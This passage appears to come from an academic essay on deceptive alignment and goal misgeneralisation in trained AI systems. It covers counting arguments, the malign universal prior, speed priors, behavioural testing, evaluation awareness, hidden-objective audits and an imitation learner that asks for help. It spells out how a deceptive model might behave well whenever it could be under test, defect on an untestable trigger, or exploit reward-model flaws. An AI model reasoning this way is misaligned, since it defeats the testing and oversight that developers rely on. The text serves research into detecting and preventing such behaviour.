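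Better search would not necessarily solve the problem. Demski pointed out that engineers often stop training early or randomly switch off parts of the network during training, although both make the best training score harder to reach. They do this because the resulting models tend to perform better on new inputs. Nobody writes down a complete standard by which these models are best, so the distinction between a correct specification and a flawed search is hard to apply to real training.

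Another participant doubted that designers could ever specify what they want precisely enough to leave a single best model. In practice, many models will have a very low loss. Researchers who study how networks train usually welcome this, because it makes training unlikely to end with a high loss. It is a problem for alignment, however, because any of these models might have the wrong goal.

### Average error and rare disasters

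Demski thought the prior would be a problem even with perfect search. Statisticians usually judge a prior by whether the learner's average error is low and its mistakes become rare. He argued that this is the wrong test when a single mistake could be catastrophic.

Part of the trouble is distribution shift. Suppose a model's average error in training is ε, and no input is more than ρ times as common in use as it was in training. Then

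$$\text{error in use} \;\le\; \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If a model that answers medical questions is wrong only about one rare drug, which accounts for one training question in 1,000, its training error is 0.1%. If a clinic that prescribes only this drug adopts the model, those questions become 1,000 times as common and every answer is wrong. If a kind of input never occurred in training, ρ is infinite and the training error puts no limit on the error in deployment.

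Testing on more examples reduces uncertainty about a model's error rate only slowly. When a model makes no mistakes on n independent test inputs, a developer can conclude with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one error in a million, the developer needs about three million inputs without a mistake, drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the model will receive in use.

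A low error rate is even less reassuring if the model can choose when to make its errors. An assistant might handle a million requests, ten of which could lead to disaster if it answered badly. If it gave one bad answer at random, the chance of that answer falling on one of those ten would be one in 100,000. An assistant with the same error rate that was waiting for such an opportunity would be certain to use it.

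Demski therefore separated a prior's "mundane" problems, such as slow learning, from the "extraordinary" problem of optimisers that the prior favours. Existing statistical tools deal with averages and long-run frequencies, and he thought one-off events would need new concepts. He suggested that bounds on regret might be more useful than maximising an expected score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' 2025 result on minimax regret is a partial step in this direction, because it limits the loss on every distribution of levels within a specified space. This limit would not protect against a model that behaved well in every simulated level but badly once it detected that it had left the simulation, unless the space also contained situations the model could not tell from real use.

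### Deceptive alignment

A model of that kind is deceptively aligned. Hubinger and colleagues gave three conditions for deceptive alignment in their 2019 paper. The model must be a mesa-optimiser whose goal extends beyond the next update to its parameters. It must understand that training is selecting for some objective, and have some idea of what it is. And it must expect the threat of modification to end eventually, either because training stops or because of something the model does.

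Good behaviour is then a sensible plan for reaching almost any long-term goal. Suppose the model would gain 1 unit, by its own standard, if it pursued its goal immediately, but training would then replace that goal. If it behaves well instead, it has a 1% chance of being deployed with the goal intact, in which case it would gain 1,000 units. Behaving well therefore yields 10 units on average, so the model behaves well. A model that cared only about the current episode would gain nothing from a later deployment, so the argument requires a long-term goal.

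An ordinary proxy goal is much easier to correct than a deceptive agent's goal. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in some of the training levels, an agent that ran to the right lost reward, so gradient descent could correct its goal. A deceptive agent would go to the coin wherever it was, because it would know that training rewards this. The new levels would improve its skill at finding coins but leave its real goal unchanged. In Bayesian terms, the honest and deceptive models predict the same training data, so the data do not change the odds between them.

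One participant in the 2021 discussion compared this to a shepherd who trains a lion cub to guard sheep by punishing it whenever it tries to eat one. The lion may learn to protect the sheep, or it may learn to avoid punishment, in which case it could one day eat the shepherd while he slept. Demski replied that if the lion could imagine hypothetical situations, the shepherd could give feedback on what it would do when nobody was watching. But he warned that a deceptive system might behave differently in hypothetical situations than in real ones. He concluded that designers would also need to give feedback, or prior information, about which kinds of thinking are acceptable.

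Some triggers cannot appear in training. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two primes that nobody has published. Anyone given the primes could check them with one multiplication, but finding them is far beyond known methods on today's computers. A model could behave well until its input contained the correct primes, and no developer could write a training example that included them. A more ordinary trigger could be news of events that happened after training ended.

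Training data can still help against deception. A deceptive model has to infer its trainers' goals and keep them separate from its own, which may make it slower or cause mistakes. If so, an honest model would score slightly higher, and gradient descent would tend to favour it. More training might also remove a proxy goal before the model understands its situation well enough to protect that goal. Whether deception is likely depends on what training favours when honest and deceptive models score equally or almost equally.

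### Counting the goals that would lead to deception

Lemma 1 in Friedl and colleagues (2026) shows that training can produce an agent with the wrong goal when several goals fit the training data. Counting arguments are meant to show that this outcome is likely. Hubinger made one in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), comparing three kinds of model that would do equally well in training.

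- A model may have the intended goal built into it. There is essentially one such goal.
- It may aim at whatever the designers want, using its knowledge of the world to work out what that is. There are several ways to do this.
- It may have some other long-term goal and behave well for strategic reasons. This goal could concern almost anything, so the number of possibilities is enormous.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the argument in a 2023 report, *Scheming AIs*. He defines a "schemer" as a model that performs well in training in order to gain power later. In the strict version of the argument, more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so we should expect training to select a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in what he calls the hazy version. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to scheme and still get high reward, so without a further reason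 to think that training avoids them, we should give substantial weight to the possibility that it produces a schemer.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply that the same reasoning absurdly implies that training should nearly always produce an overfitted network, which gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones. The implication follows because far more functions overfit than generalise, since an overfitted function can give any answer outside the training set.

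Their example is a network that learned to add two numbers of up to four digits from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992}.$$

If training picked one of these functions at random, that function would have a one in 19,999 chance of getting any particular new problem right. The share of these functions that get more than half of the new problems right is too small for standard software to calculate, yet the real network generalised.

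Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalise badly. The group added a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks had near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on a further test set. Many of them were close, in parameter space, to a network that normal training had found, which scored 98.5% on its test. Gradient descent passed many bad solutions on its way to a good one, so its solution was not a random draw from the functions that fit.

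### Counting programs instead of functions

Belrose and Pope's example is a good refutation of the strict argument, which treats every goal as equally likely. Hubinger accepted that counting functions gives the wrong answer but said he had never meant to count functions. He would count the programs that implement them, because many more programs implement a simple function than a complex one.

To see why, suppose that every program is 100 bits long. A rule that captures the pattern in the data takes 20 bits, and the other 80 can be anything, such as comments that the computer ignores. A table that memorises the training examples takes 70 bits, and the other 30 determine its answers on other inputs. Then 2⁸⁰ programs use the rule and 2³⁰ memorise, so a program chosen at random from the two groups almost always generalises. This count predicts the success of the addition network.

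It can still favour deception. Suppose that any capable model needs 50 bits for understanding the world and making plans. A model with the intended goal needs another g bits to specify it. A deceptive model needs d bits for reasoning about how to do well in training, but its goal can be almost anything, so the bits that describe the goal are free. The ratio of deceptive programs to aligned ones is

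$$\frac{2^{\,50-d}}{2^{\,50-g}} = 2^{\,g-d}.$$

In this count, deceptive programs outnumber aligned ones if the intended goal takes more bits to specify (g) than deception takes to carry out (d). The disagreement is about which is larger. To illustrate with invented numbers, if g is 20 and d is 5, deceptive programs outnumber aligned ones by 32,768 to 1. If d is 25 instead, aligned programs outnumber deceptive ones by 32 to 1. If only one in 1,000 settings of the free bits produces a stable long-term goal, the number of deceptive programs falls by a factor of 1,000, which is equivalent to adding about ten bits to d.

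Both quantities are hard to estimate. A model trained on a lot of text may already understand training and strategic behaviour, which would make d small. It may also already represent what its designers want, and g would then be small too, because a short pointer to that concept would be enough. Wentworth has argued that human values may be a natural concept that many learning systems would acquire, which would make a learned goal less likely to be only a rough approximation of them. Hubinger replied that this would make proxy goals less likely, but not deception. A deceptive model also has an accurate concept of the intended goal, and uses it to decide how to behave in training.

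In a related comment on the essay, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes said that counting and simplicity describe the same thing, because a program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies "helpfulness", and whatever happens to fill the gap becomes the goal. He added that the argument applies only to a model capable of scheming. Nearly every long-term goal is compatible with training for such a model, but the CoinRun agent couldn't scheme, so only goals that happened to fit its levels could survive training.

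Belrose and Pope doubt that models have anything like a separate place where a goal is stored. They regard goals as a way of summarising behaviour, and think a network learns many habits suited to particular contexts. They also argue that even an explicit internal standard need not become a goal in the wider sense. For example, a hospital system might generate many plans for an operation and pick the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. If it searches through enough plans, it will find odd ones that exploit errors in the classifier, such as endlessly cleaning the operating theatre instead of operating. But it will not start blackmailing the hospital's managers, because the classifier learned from ordinary medical plans and nothing in its training would lead it to give blackmail an extreme score.

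This example shows convincingly that an internal search does not by itself produce a schemer. It is less convincing about agents trained to pursue results over many steps in varied settings, because that training rewards them for finding unusual plans that work.

Programs are also only a stand-in for networks. Hubinger said he would be happy to count settings of a network's actual parameters, but that nobody understood these well enough to do so effectively. Singular learning theory, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues applied to goals in 2025, offers a possible way, but it would require comparing the local learning coefficients of an honest solution and a deceptive one that perform equally well. Neither side of the 2024 debate had these measurements.

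### What the success of deep learning shows

Belrose and Pope take the commercial success of deep learning as evidence that networks are strongly biased towards generalising as people want. Several replies dispute this inference. Engineers change the data or the architecture when a network generalises badly, so the networks that people use are the ones left after a long process of selection. Their success shows that this process often works when engineers can see the failure, but a deceptive model would pass the engineers' tests, so they would not see that it had failed.

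Another commenter defended part of their case with the CoinRun results. Astronomically many strange policies would go to the coin in the 2% of training levels where it was placed at random and do something else in other levels, yet the agent learned to collect coins. This is evidence that a little data can have a broad effect, which a popular form of the counting argument leaves out. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, says that an AI may pursue something other than its training target because there are many ways to perform well in training. That reason alone is not enough, because it applies equally to speech recognition, which usually generalises well.

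Belrose and Pope also give reasons to expect a bias against scheming. Deep networks behave somewhat like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with long chains of reasoning. Networks also prefer functions whose output changes gradually with the input, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed. Both reasons are now weaker. Reasoning models can spread a long argument over many written steps. The models that Dubiński and colleagues tested in 2026 behaved normally until an unusual format appeared in the prompt, then changed character completely. This shows that networks can learn such a switch, but not that they would invent one unprompted, because the fine-tuning data had contained the cue.

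The essay concludes that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less, which is much lower than its arguments support. Even after one reason to expect scheming is refuted, its probability still depends on other evidence, and the essay leaves a full discussion of that evidence to later work.

### The choice of what to count

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) compares the dispute to a puzzle from probability theory. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord (a straight line between two points on the circle) is chosen at random. The puzzle is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

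1. If one chooses the chord's two endpoints at random, the probability is 1/3.
2. If one picks a random radius and then a random point on it, and draws the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2.
3. If one picks a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint, the probability is 1/4.

The methods disagree because each treats something different as equally likely, and "random" has no definite meaning until we specify how the chord is produced. The post argues that the same is true of a "random" goal. Counting goals, programs or parameter settings already assumes something about how training works.

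Critics in the comments replied that almost every reasonable way of counting gives friendly goals a tiny share. The post's author answered by analogy that perhaps only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Evolution still produced legs, because it selected for them. The author accepts that counting provides some evidence, but says this evidence is weaker the more the count departs from how developers actually train their systems.

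That is a sensible middle position. Someone who watched the chords being drawn could find out which method applied, so the chord puzzle does not make every method equally good. Similarly, for neural networks, we can measure what training favours, as Brown and Young did for colours and shapes.

### The malign universal prior

An older, related disagreement about simplicity concerns Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning. The learner considers every possible computer program as an explanation of its data and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. It discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts with the rest. This weighting, called the universal prior, favours short programs but ignores how long they take to run.

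Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that the Solomonoff prior could be malign, and Mark Xu restated the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior Is Malign* (2020). The argument has five premises.

1. Some short programs simulate whole universes with simple laws, and run for long enough that intelligent life develops inside them.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, and realise that a learner elsewhere may be using the universal prior to make important decisions.
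3. The beings can control part of their own universe that a short rule could pick out as a program's output. The program "run this universe and read that part" is then one of the learner's hypotheses.
4. The beings can work out what data the learner is likely to see. They output accurate predictions until a decision matters to them, and then output whatever serves their aims.
5. Their program is short enough to have more weight than the honest explanation of the data.

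The fifth premise is the most surprising. An honest explanation has to specify both the laws of the learner's universe and where in that universe the data come from, such as a particular camera. Specifying the location may take many bits, because data could come from a vast number of places. The beings can choose an output location that is easy to describe and concentrate on data that feed important decisions. Suppose each universe takes 400 bits to specify, the camera's location takes 300, and the beings' output rule and choice of target together take 250. Their program is then 50 bits shorter than the honest one and has about 10¹⁵ times the weight.

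Nobody can calculate the actual numbers, so the fifth premise remains a guess. Part of the beings' advantage comes from a feature of the prior that could be corrected. If the designers gave extra weight to explanations in which the data are used to make important decisions, honest programs would benefit too. The second premise could fail because the beings do not care about other universes, or because competing groups cancel out each other's influence. A further objection is that a malign program loses weight when it makes a false prediction. If it gave the true observation a probability of one in 1,000, its weight relative to an accurate rival would fall by a factor of 1,000. This limits the damage only if one false prediction does little harm.

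Michael Cohen, who has proposed a way to guard against such programs, said in 2021 that a learner using only its most probable hypothesis would probably be safe in theory, but he wanted protection in case he was wrong. That seems a reasonable response to an argument whose premises are hard to test and whose conclusion would be serious if true.

### Whether this applies to neural networks

Belrose and Pope deny that the argument applies to neural networks. They say that work on scheming seems to have grown out of Christiano's speculation, and point out that no physical computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. One reply was that concerns about scheming are older than Christiano's posts, and that arguments about trained models never involve life evolving inside a simulation.

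They are right about the literal version, because a network performs limited computation for each output and cannot simulate a universe in which life evolves. In the 2021 discussion, Hubinger was not sure that the universal prior and a neural network's prior were closely connected. He thought that a neural network's prior could be malign even if the universal prior was not, for instance because deceptive networks are easy for gradient descent to find.

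Demski argued that nobody knows how to prove that a model containing an agent must be more complicated than a model that only makes predictions, even though the agent needs goals and plans as well as knowledge. When the data describe people and organisations, an accurate model already has to represent goals and planning, so including an agent that reuses these parts adds little complexity. The experiments on emergent misalignment partly support this, since fine-tuning seems to have drawn on malicious characters that the models already represented. However, those models did not hide their misalignment in order to pass training, so the experiments are not evidence about deception.

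### Penalising computation

A natural remedy is a prior that also penalises running time, known as a speed prior. One standard measure, Levin complexity, gives a program of ℓ bits that runs for t steps a cost of

$$\ell + \log_2 t.$$

Doubling a program's running time adds the same penalty as one extra bit of code, so simulating a universe for 2²⁰⁰ steps adds 200 bits. An honest explanation that simulates the learner's own universe incurs a similar penalty, but a fast approximation that predicts the data directly does not. Byrnes accepts that speed is evidence against deception, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its false account, but he thinks this evidence may be very weak.

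The logarithm makes the penalty mild. If a model could either store n bits of an answer or calculate them in t steps, calculating scores better whenever log₂ t is less than n. For 30 bits, the model can therefore take up to about a billion steps. Demski considered replacing the logarithm with a steeper function f(t), so that the limit becomes the t at which f(t) = n. If f(t) is t/1,000, for example, the limit for 30 bits is only 30,000 steps.

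A steeper penalty has a different problem. The maximum work a human brain does per action stays roughly constant throughout life, so its total running time grows only in proportion to the number of actions. The running time of any program that keeps producing outputs grows at least that fast. Demski concluded that a penalty on how running time grows cannot exclude humanlike intelligence without excluding everything else that runs indefinitely. A system that controls traffic for years could also complete a long calculation by doing a little of it at each step.

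Designers could still cap computation per step, but a participant in the 2021 discussion pointed out that a cap low enough to prevent a model from planning might also make it useless. Hubinger and colleagues had noted another drawback in 2019. Penalising computation time makes learned search less likely, but if search appears anyway, the penalty favours a mesa-objective that is quick to evaluate, and so favours a proxy over the intended goal if the proxy is much faster to evaluate.

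In a standard language model, every setting of the parameters does the same number of calculations for each word, so ordinary training does not reward a faster method. The size of the network does limit how much computation a method can use. Hubinger has argued that speed matters less and simplicity more in larger networks, because they have room for methods that need more computation. If he is right, any protection that limited computation provides will weaken as developers build larger models.

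### Minimal circuits

A logic circuit provides a cleaner test of the idea because, if each gate operates once, the number of gates measures how much computation the circuit does. In 2018 Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit that performs a task could ever contain a harmful optimiser. There is an intuitive argument that it could not. A deceptive circuit computes that good behaviour would serve its goal, and then computes what good behaviour is. Removing the first step should leave a smaller circuit that does the task equally well.

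Hubinger argued in 2019 that this reasoning fails for some tasks. Suppose a task involves so many cases that a small circuit cannot store a policy for each. The circuit then has to search for a good policy for each new case, much as a training algorithm does. If this search tends to find deceptive policies, the smallest circuit for the whole task will produce them. That circuit need not choose the smallest policy in each case, because searching for that policy would take more gates.

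This shows that minimal size does not always rule out deception, provided that searches for good policies tend to find deceptive ones. The counting debate did not settle whether they do. The intuitive case also has a gap, because the step that reasons about the goal may not be easy to remove if the circuit uses the same gates to reason about the task.

A limit on gates also allows a great deal of computation. For a yes-or-no question about n bits of input, a circuit can store every answer in a table of roughly 2ⁿ gates. With 100 bits of input, the table would need about 10³⁰ gates, so a preference for small circuits could still favour one that does an enormous amount of search over one that stores the table. Even a proof that the smallest circuit is safe would not show that the circuit produced by training is safe, because training has no reliable way to find the smallest one.

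### What each side would add

Besides a correct choice of objective, data and prior, Wentworth would require that no learned optimiser can exploit the search. His version sets a demanding standard for "correct", because the prior must already handle cases such as Dr Nefarious as the designers want.

Demski would also require a strong argument that training will not produce a malign optimiser, or has only a very small chance of doing so. Arguments that deception is unlikely in one particular scenario do not satisfy him, because they do not rule out other ways it could arise. Hubinger asks for somewhat less. He would count it as significant progress if a training process undermined the known reasons for expecting its prior to be malign, even if unknown reasons might remain. For both, a low average error is not enough, and the condition must also cover errors that a model makes rarely and on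 purpose.

Belrose and Pope see no need for a special condition against scheming. They think what matters is that a system behaves well in all the situations it is likely to meet, and they expect training data that illustrate good behaviour to achieve much of this. They also say it is a major open question which patterns in the data will dominate in unfamiliar situations. Their case therefore makes deception look less likely but gives no assurance against simpler, non-deceptive failures like that of the CoinRun agent, which ran past the coin.

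## Testing a trained model and asking for help when goals disagree

Designers can use arguments about data and priors to judge which goal a model is more likely to have learned, but these arguments seldom settle the question. To find out, designers can test the trained model in situations where its possible goals call for different actions.

### Designing a test

A useful test has four steps.

1. List the goals that fit the training data. Measurements on small agents, such as latent policy gradients, can suggest which of them the model is most likely to have learned.
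2. Build situations in which these goals call for different actions, either by hand or with a program that searches for levels with high regret.
3. Check separately that the model is still competent in those situations.
4. Write down what each goal predicts before the test, then record which prediction matches the model's choice.

Testers could first put a mouse trained with the cheese in the corner into new mazes with the cheese still in the corner. A mouse that reaches the cheese can cope with the new walls. The testers would then move the cheese within the same mazes. If the mouse still runs to the corner, a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

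A success rate is hard to interpret without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent in *CoinRun* with the coin always at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that always moved right, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from having partly learned the intended goal. In one level, the agent had the coin visible behind it but kept jumping against the right-hand wall. A test with every coin well off the route to the right would have distinguished more clearly between the goals of collecting the coin and moving right.

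Testing an agent for honesty requires testers who know more than the people who gave the training feedback. Friedl and colleagues point out that better instruments can reveal what was previously hidden. Astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from irregularities in Uranus's orbit before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. Similarly, running programs on many inputs could reveal faulty ones that the engineer had approved. The agent's verdicts on those programs would show whether it was honest or simulating the engineer.

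### What a perfect score means

A short calculation explains the earlier rule that n independent tests without a failure put a model's failure rate below about 3/n. If the model fails in a share p of situations, it passes all n tests with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

A model that fails 1% of the time has a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, of passing all 300 tests. If a model passes all 300, we can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. If it fails one, that upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

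The tests must be independent. Suppose testers use 30 mazes with ten starting positions in each, and the mouse always behaves the same way wherever it starts in a given maze. Their 300 runs then give only 30 independent results, and a perfect score puts the failure rate below about 9.5%.

The limit also applies only to the distribution the tests were drawn from. If the tests left out a kind of situation that makes up 10% of use, the model could fail nearly 11% of the time overall, even if it fails at most 1% of the time elsewhere.

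Random tests find a proxy goal slowly when it rarely calls for different behaviour from the intended goal. If the two goals differ in 1% of situations, a model that fails in every one of those situations still has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests. One test built to separate the goals would expose it. Passing 300 such tests is strong evidence against that proxy, but not against a proxy that nobody thought to test.

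### How far known behaviour limits new behaviour

Testers want to predict what a trained model will do in situations they cannot reproduce. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far behaviour in known settings makes this possible. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the decision with the highest expected utility. They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that its causal model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. The observer sees the decisions, their circumstances and the resulting utility, but not the causal model.

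In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Testers want to know what it will choose for patients who also take a drug that sets their blood pressure to a particular level. In training, 40% of patients already had this level. Treatment B worked for all of them, and treatment A for half.

Nobody has seen how the other 60% would respond at that level. One causal model that fits all the data predicts that, with the drug, B will work for 80% of patients and A for 20%. Another fits equally well but predicts 40% for B and 80% for A. A system with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A.

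Let q be the share of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, and g the advantage of B over A among them. For this simple case, the theorem from Bellot and colleagues limits the advantage Δ that the system expects B to have in the new situation:

$$qg-(1-q)\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;qg+(1-q).$$

Here q is 0.4 and g is 0.5, so Δ lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Because Δ could be negative or positive, the observer cannot rule out either treatment. To rule out A, the lower limit would have to be above zero. Even if B had always worked and A had always failed, this would require more than half the training patients to have had the new blood pressure. If none had, q would be 0 and Δ could be anything from −1 to 1.

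Observing the system in several environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only which variables will change, not how, past behaviour cannot exclude any decision. Relaxing the assumptions widens the range. If the system's beliefs about the training environment can be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between distributions, the limits become about −0.55 and 0.88.

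The calculation so far assumes that the observer knows what the system is trying to maximise. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with its own standard of health, which counts as healthy at least 90% of the patients the intended standard counts as healthy. The limits are then −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two standards relate, the system's behaviour gives no information about its choice in the new situation.

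These limits allow for every causal model that fits the data, however strange. An observer with reason to think some models are unlikely can make narrower predictions, but this requires knowledge of the system's prior or internal workings as well as its past behaviour.

### When a model recognises a test

Behavioural tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. A deceptively aligned model could break this assumption by behaving well whenever it detects a possible test.

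Adding more tests of the same kind may not help. Suppose testers initially think there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and a 50% chance that such a model could recognise every test in their collection, perhaps because the tests share a style. A model with a hidden goal that did not recognise them would fail at least one. After a perfect score, the probability of a hidden goal is still

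$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9}\approx 5.3\%.$$

Another thousand tests in the same style would leave this figure unchanged.

A model may behave well because it might be in a test, even if it isn't certain that it is. If it would gain 1 unit by misbehaving successfully and lose 99 by getting caught, misbehaving has a positive expected value only when the model assigns a probability below 1% to being in a test. Such a model would behave well in almost any situation that looked slightly artificial.

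In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models could tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human baseline was 0.92. That model is now well over a year old, so its score is a poor guide to what current systems can do. Recognising tests is not evidence of a hidden goal, since an honest model could do it too.

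### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a model can help when its behaviour is ambiguous or misleading. To measure how much, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They taught it about flaws in reward models, the networks that predict how people will rate an answer, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws that it had not been rewarded for exploiting.

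Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included sparse autoencoders and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only prompt the model and read its answers. This suggests that access to a model's internals and training data is valuable, but four teams and one model are a small sample. The researchers had also put the objective there themselves, using training data that described the flaws, and a goal that arose by accident might leave fewer clues.

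Some policies, such as decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the input that ends in a decision. In a tree for credit applications, the first question might be whether the customer already has a loan, and the next whether the account balance is above a certain amount. Researchers often train a neural network and then build a tree that imitates it, but the tree may not match the network exactly. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids this problem with SYMPOL, a method that trains the tree itself by reinforcement learning.

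The researchers used SYMPOL to train an agent to reach a goal in a small grid world containing lava. The agent solved the task consistently, but its decision tree showed that it had not captured the actual task. It got stuck when the researchers moved the goal or the lava, as they had expected from reading the tree. They then retrained it on varied layouts. The researchers call the original failure goal misgeneralisation, but it is not a clear case under Langosco and colleagues' definition, because an agent that gets stuck has also lost some of its capability.

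The example still shows that reading a policy can reveal a fault before any test does. The method is hard to extend to systems such as language models because tree-based models have significant limitations with images and text (Marton, 2026, *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*).

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Sometimes no test available before deployment can show which of several possible goals a model has learned. A system can then keep several models and ask a person when they disagree. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) prove in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that such a learner can limit the harm a malign model does.

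The learner tries to imitate a human demonstrator. It starts with a collection of models, each with a prior weight, that assign a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the learner updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

1. It ranks the models by weight. A model counts as plausible if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
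2. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any plausible model gives.
3. It takes each action with that lowest probability. The probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and it uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator to act instead.

In symbols, if Π is the set of plausible models and h is everything that has happened so far, the imitator takes action a with probability

$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(a\mid h), \qquad\text{and asks with probability}\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\pi(a\mid h).$$

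Suppose three plausible models give "send the invoice" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and "offer a discount" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The imitator sends the invoice with probability 0.7, offers a discount with probability 0.1 and asks for help with probability 0.2. Now suppose a fourth plausible model gives probability 1 to the demonstrator deleting the customer's records. The lowest probability for every action is now 0, so the imitator always asks for help. When the demonstrator sends the invoice, the fourth model's weight falls to 0.

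A malign model can therefore make the imitator ask unnecessary questions, but cannot make the imitator act without the agreement of every other plausible model. If the plausible models include the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never takes an action on its own with higher probability than the demonstrator would.

### What the imitator guarantees

Cohen and colleagues tried the method on a toy problem in which a travel agent chooses restaurants for three clients. For each request, she decides on four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. She says yes to each with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client, which gives 3¹², or 531,441, possible models of her behaviour. A client leaves once the choices clearly don't match these probabilities. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times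 per run on average, or roughly 4% of the times a client wanted a restaurant.

The general results concern a world that never resets, so a mistake could have permanent effects. Let w be the prior weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. The probability that the true model ever drops out of the plausible set is at most α/w. The amount of asking is also limited:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta(h_{<t})^3\right]\;\le\;\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

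Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must shrink towards zero, although the imitator may never stop asking completely. Another theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that the imitator causes an event the demonstrator would be very unlikely to cause, while the true model remains plausible. This bound approaches zero as the demonstrator's probability of causing the event approaches zero.

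In practice, these bounds are extremely loose. For the travel agent, α was 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models started with equal weight, the right-hand side of the formula above is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, although the imitator asked only a few hundred questions. With two actions, an α of 0.001, a w of 0.1 and 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events is uninformative unless the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is below roughly one in 10³⁴⁵⁰⁰⁰. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on the prior a weakness and do not know whether a better bound is possible.

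The theorems also assume that the collection contains the true model of the demonstrator. The researchers accept that this is infeasible in many contexts, because a computer model of a person will always differ from the person. And designers have to choose α well below the true model's prior weight, which they can only estimate.

If the correct model has a low prior weight, the imitator could ask for help far too often. In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post introducing the result, one reader imagined N models of equal weight, with each wrong model set to make its mistake at a different time. The imitator would have to ask for help about N times, which is hopeless if N is astronomically large. One of the paper's authors thought this absurdly unlikely, since most of the wrong models would probably fail on the first few observations.

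Another commenter sketched a method that needs fewer questions. It assumes yes-or-no predictions, a predictable demonstrator, a total prior weight of at most ε for all malign models and a weight of at least δ for the true one. The number of questions is then roughly

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

If the malign models together have 32 times the weight of the true one, the second term is only 32. But one participant in the discussion thought there was a significant probability that this ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more. The guarantee therefore depends on the same uncertain ratio as the debate over the malign universal prior.

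### Hubinger's objection

Hubinger welcomed the approach but doubted that it would apply to how developers train AI systems. The imitator searches the whole set of models and keeps track of every plausible one. Gradient descent is a local search that adjusts one network at a time, and Hubinger expected developers to keep using local search because it is far more efficient. If that search produces a single deceptive network, there is no honest model to disagree with it.

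A participant in the discussion suggested training several networks from different random starting points. Hubinger answered that networks from the same training process tend to behave alike. In the CoinRun experiments, for example, several training runs produced agents that ran to the right, so a group of them would pass the coin together without asking for help. Different starting points can help in other cases. In the yellow gem experiments, some agents relied on the red channel of the image and others on the green, so they would disagree about where to go.

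The same participant proposed training one network to predict well in a huge variety of artificial worlds, where it would be penalised for confident mistakes and could ask for help. If the real world resembled a random draw from those worlds, the network could not tell training from use. Hubinger thought no competitive system could remain so ignorant of its situation, because any access to internet text would reveal things like the date. The two agreed that much depended on whether the artificial worlds included something like the real one.

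### Learning two possible rewards

Armstrong and colleagues built a practical system that considers more than one possible goal. Their agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward, and saved images from them. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these images with those from training and produced two possible reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end of the level and one for getting the coin.

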